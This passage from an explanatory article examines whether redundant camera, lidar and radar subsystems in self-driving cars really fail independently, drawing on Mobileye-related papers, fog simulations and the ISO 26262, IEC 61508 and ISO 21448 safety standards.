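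Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, made the same case on behalf of Intel, Mobileye's parent company. Weast argues that if each subsystem has a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours, the two will fail together once in 100 million hours. Weast calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but it is 2,000 times safer by the paper's own figure of one injury accident in 50,000 hours for people. A fleet of 100 cars could test one subsystem in a few months, since the 3/p rule requires 300 hours from each car.

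All of these figures depend on how often the subsystems fail together. If 1% of each subsystem's failures came from a cause that disabled both, Weast's system would fail about once in a million hours, a hundred times the rate found by multiplying the subsystems' failure rates. In the 2017 scheme, a correlation of 0.01 between two subsystems corresponds to a c of nearly 800, so even weakly correlated subsystems can be far from "approximately independent."

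Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that, in Germany, showing directly that a vehicle's perception is safe enough would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images, and that labelling them would cost about a third of the country's yearly economic output. Using two independent subsystems would reduce the number to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise it to about 37 billion.

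### Are the sensors independent?

Mobileye has good physical reasons to expect its sensors to fail in different ways. Bad weather affects cameras more than radar, while metal objects can confuse radar but rarely confuse cameras. Fog and heavy rain affect both cameras and lidar, but the 2017 paper argues that cameras then tend to miss objects, while lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there. It adds that a vehicle will slow down when its sensors are working poorly, which makes any mistake less dangerous.

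However, fog also weakens lidar's signal, as Possenti and colleagues note, and a weak signal can hide an object, so lidar can miss objects as well as report false ones. In Pan and colleagues' simulation, the camera and lidar detectors each miss objects with probability 0.60 in fog. If fog covered 1% of driving and neither detector missed anything otherwise, each would fail 0.6% of the time. Multiplying those rates, as if the failures were independent, predicts that both would fail together 0.0036% of the time. They would actually do so 0.36% of the time, a hundred times as often, because fog impairs both. Mobileye pairs lidar with radar, which works much better in fog, so its rate of joint failure should be lower.

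Public measurements of how often real cameras, lidars and radars fail together seem to be scarce. Possenti and colleagues found that most research covers one type of sensor at a time, or at most cameras with lidar, and they know of no systematic catalogue of how different faults interact. Gottschalk and colleagues ran a toy experiment in which each network saw the same three-dimensional digit from a different direction. This reduced the correlations between the networks' errors more than their other methods did, but not enough to achieve the savings expected from independence. The experiment is weak evidence against Mobileye's approach, because two views of a digit differ far less than a photograph and a radar echo.

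### What safety standards require

Functional-safety standards mostly require engineers to argue for independence rather than measure it. Under ISO 26262, the main standard of this kind for road vehicles, engineers who divide a safety requirement between two redundant parts must analyse dependent failures. They look for anything that could make both parts fail, such as a shared power supply, and for ways one part's failure could spread to the other. The IEC 61508 checklist for common-cause failures serves a similar purpose.

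According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 also highly recommends statistical testing of software at its strictest safety level, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. A search for shared causes is therefore often the best evidence available. For trained modules, the search would have to cover shared training images, labelling rules and base models as well as shared wiring.

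ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and a camera that can't see through fog isn't malfunctioning. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise from the limits of systems working as designed. Engineers who looked for dependent failures only under ISO 26262 could find that two detectors share no wiring, software or power supply, and still overlook the weather that blinds both.
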